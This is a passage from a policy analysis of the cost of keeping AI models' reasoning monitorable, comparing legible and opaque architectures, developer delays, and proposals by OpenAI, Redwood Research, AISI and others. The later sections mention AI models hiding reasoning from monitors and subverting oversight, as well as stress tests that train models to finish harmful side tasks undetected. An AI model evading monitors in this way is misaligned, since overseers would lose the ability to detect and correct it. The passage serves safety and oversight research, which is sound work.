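| 100 | Weight-sparse training, low estimate | 34.3 | 20.4 | 14.1 |
| 1,000 | Weight-sparse training, high estimate | 51.5 | 30.6 | 21.2 |

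The delay varies by a factor of about 2.4 across this range of growth rates, but it depends far more on the multiplier. On these figures, avoiding loops delays developers by a few months at most, while weight-sparse training delays them by more than a year even at the fastest growth rate.

Faster progress shortens the delay because the developer needs less time to make up the same factor, but the rival still has m times as much effective compute at any given moment. Each month of delay also matters more, because effective compute grows by 14% a month at the slowest rate in the table, 25% at the middle rate and 39% at the fastest. The formula also assumes that everyone progresses at the same rate. If AI systems increasingly drive their own development, as Pachocki expects on the current path, a rival could use its better model to improve the next one sooner, and the gap would widen.

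A constant multiplier gives a constant delay. If the multiplier grows with scale, the delay lengthens by

12 · (α/β − 1) months for each year of the rival's progress

where α and β are the loss exponents of the unconstrained and legible models. The growth rate g cancels out. With α at 0.05 and β at 0.049, the delay grows by about a week a year. With β at 0.045, it grows by about six weeks a year. The scaling experiments on concept models cannot rule out the first case, but a developer could live with it for a long time. A higher loss floor would be more serious, because beyond some point no delay would be long enough for the legible model to catch up.

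The formula covers only training. It leaves out the time needed to interpret a model and the cost of longer answers, and it relies on multipliers measured in models much smaller than frontier models.

### Cheaper interpreters and better hardware

AI systems could do much of the reading, and they are getting better and cheaper at it. Pachocki sees promise in training monitors that combine direct access to a network's internals with what they learn from its chain of thought. Tools can also reduce the human labour. AISI has released Transect, open-source software that helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide what to investigate and check their interpretation against the transcript.

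An automated interpreter would lower the cost of the first requirement the most, because most of that cost comes from reading. Someone would still have to check the interpreter, which is harder if it is itself a large model that nobody can read. Automated reading would also save little on weight-sparse models, whose main cost is training.

Better hardware and software could shorten the delay, but probably not by enough. Skipping zero weights could bring at most a threefold speed-up. At fifteenfold yearly growth, that would take 4.9 months off the delay, leaving developers about 16 to 26 months behind. To cut the delay to three months, researchers would need to reduce the multiplier by a factor of 50 to 500.

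### When rivals decline to pay

A developer with a long enough lead can afford a cost multiplier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) gives one indication of that lead. Two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity as closed frontier models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

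At fifteenfold yearly growth, a lead of 4 to 7 months could offset a multiplier of about 2.5 to 5, compared with about 4 to 10 for the earlier gap. A leading developer could avoid loops and still stay ahead of these open models, but not if it switched to weight-sparse training. The comparison covers only one field, and the leading developer's closest rivals, other companies with closed models, may be much closer behind.

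The leading companies already spend compute on some oversight. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that OpenAI puts the compute overhead of monitoring its own systems at 20%. TNW doesn't specify what the 20% is a share of. If monitoring took a fifth of the compute that would otherwise go to training, that would be equivalent to a multiplier of 1.25 and a delay of about a month, about the same as the lowest estimate for avoiding loops.

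The main argument for a common rule is that if every developer accepts the same multiplier, nobody falls behind and the whole industry reaches each level of capability later. But a common rule can still affect companies unequally. Understanding AI cites an independent test in which OpenAI's Astra had 8.6 times better odds of solving a reasoning task without a chain of thought than the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. On a task that Fable solved half the time, Astra would succeed about 90% of the time. A cap on silent reasoning would therefore restrict OpenAI first, and a competitor might support it for that reason alone.

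Comparing a legible model with an unconstrained one also assumes the unconstrained developer never has to stop. Pachocki expects AI progress to be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". At fifteenfold growth, a one-month halt sets a developer back as much as losing a multiplier of 1.25. A developer that avoids loops would roughly break even if that spared it one such halt over the period.

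Legibility also gives developers evidence they would otherwise have to find elsewhere, a benefit the delay formula leaves out. *Loss of Oversight*, which draws on interviews with 25 experts, notes that safety arguments increasingly rely on detecting undesired behaviour, including through audits before release and investigations after incidents. According to Understanding AI, much of what investigators know about the attack on Hugging Face comes from the agents' written reasoning.

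### Why a later return may cost more

The multiplier for avoiding a design will probably rise as researchers improve that design. Suppose that readable models start with a multiplier of 1.24, and that opaque designs gain an extra 10% in efficiency every year because more people work on them. After five years the multiplier would be about 2, and the delay would have grown from one month to three. Products, software and staff expertise built around opaque designs would also make it harder to return to readable ones.

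Redwood Research argues in its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) that a company can abandon an insufficiently monitorable architecture more cheaply early in research than after scaling it up. Redwood therefore wants disclosure to cover internal prototypes as well as released models. It also asks companies to reveal roughly how much of their research compute and how many of their researchers they devote to architectures that might allow much more hidden reasoning. Outsiders could then see a company committing to such an architecture before the decision became expensive to reverse.

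This argument favours acting before the evidence is complete, but early rules also have a downside. If researchers later found a way to read the internals of looped models, developers would have given up the savings for nothing. Continued investment in readable designs would keep a return to them affordable without ruling out looped models. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, from the policy think tank IAPS, also recommends developing ways to monitor next-generation architectures in case efforts to preserve current ones fail.

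### Current commitments

OpenAI says it wants to preserve monitorability, and in October 2026 its research leaders agreed that this "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI", as quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They did not say in their statement how much compute or capability the company would give up. In November, Pachocki proposed common limits but did not specify an initial limit or when it might take effect, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the proposal.

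OpenAI's research leaders made their statement in reply to the open letter that Korbak, Balesni and Wang wrote after their disputed dismissals. In it, the three asked companies not to reduce monitorability further, which amounts to a freeze at the current level. Developers would give up little at first, because they could keep the designs they have, but they would give up more with every efficiency gain they had to refuse.

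Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to host outside auditors. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Goodfire and Apollo Research. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, or two person-years of work. They will assess, among other claims, whether the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert oversight would be detectable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

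Redwood's proposal would give assessors more specific things to verify. Companies would publish the approximate distribution of opaque serial depth across near-frontier models, defined as those at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. A company could express depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, which would reveal less about its design. Assessors might not need to see the architecture if they could interview employees and receive reports from whistleblowers.

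Redwood suggests comparing how much a new method raises ability without a chain of thought with how much it raises ability overall. This would identify methods that disproportionately improve silent reasoning, even if they leave depth unchanged. Redwood also proposes regular stress tests, perhaps every six months, in which testers try to make a model complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. They would start with a simple prompt and progress to training the model to evade detection. Outside experts would see the unredacted results and run their own experiments.

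Finally, each company would publish a policy on how it trades performance against monitorability. Redwood accepts that this reporting would expose some intellectual property. The reports would give a regulator the measurements it needs to set a limit and estimate the burden on developers, though they would not make any model more legible.

AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) identifies the technical practices that AISI considers most urgent at frontier developers and explains how AISI will work with industry to develop them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had already recommended in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that companies make monitorability a key metric in development and deployment decisions. It warned that commercial pressure could eliminate this way of monitoring models' reasoning.

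Existing rules mostly require reporting and auditing. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time the model reaches the market. According to TNW, the report must include five randomly selected samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. A developer could supply these samples even if nobody could read the model's reasoning.

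Signatories of the voluntary White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The milestones CNA lists cover alignment, unexpected access to other systems and board oversight, but include no minimum for legibility.

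IAPS recommends that governments build infrastructure now to verify monitorability, before deciding whether to require it, and that developers publish monitorability results with each model. It considers both steps worthwhile whatever the size of the monitorability tax.
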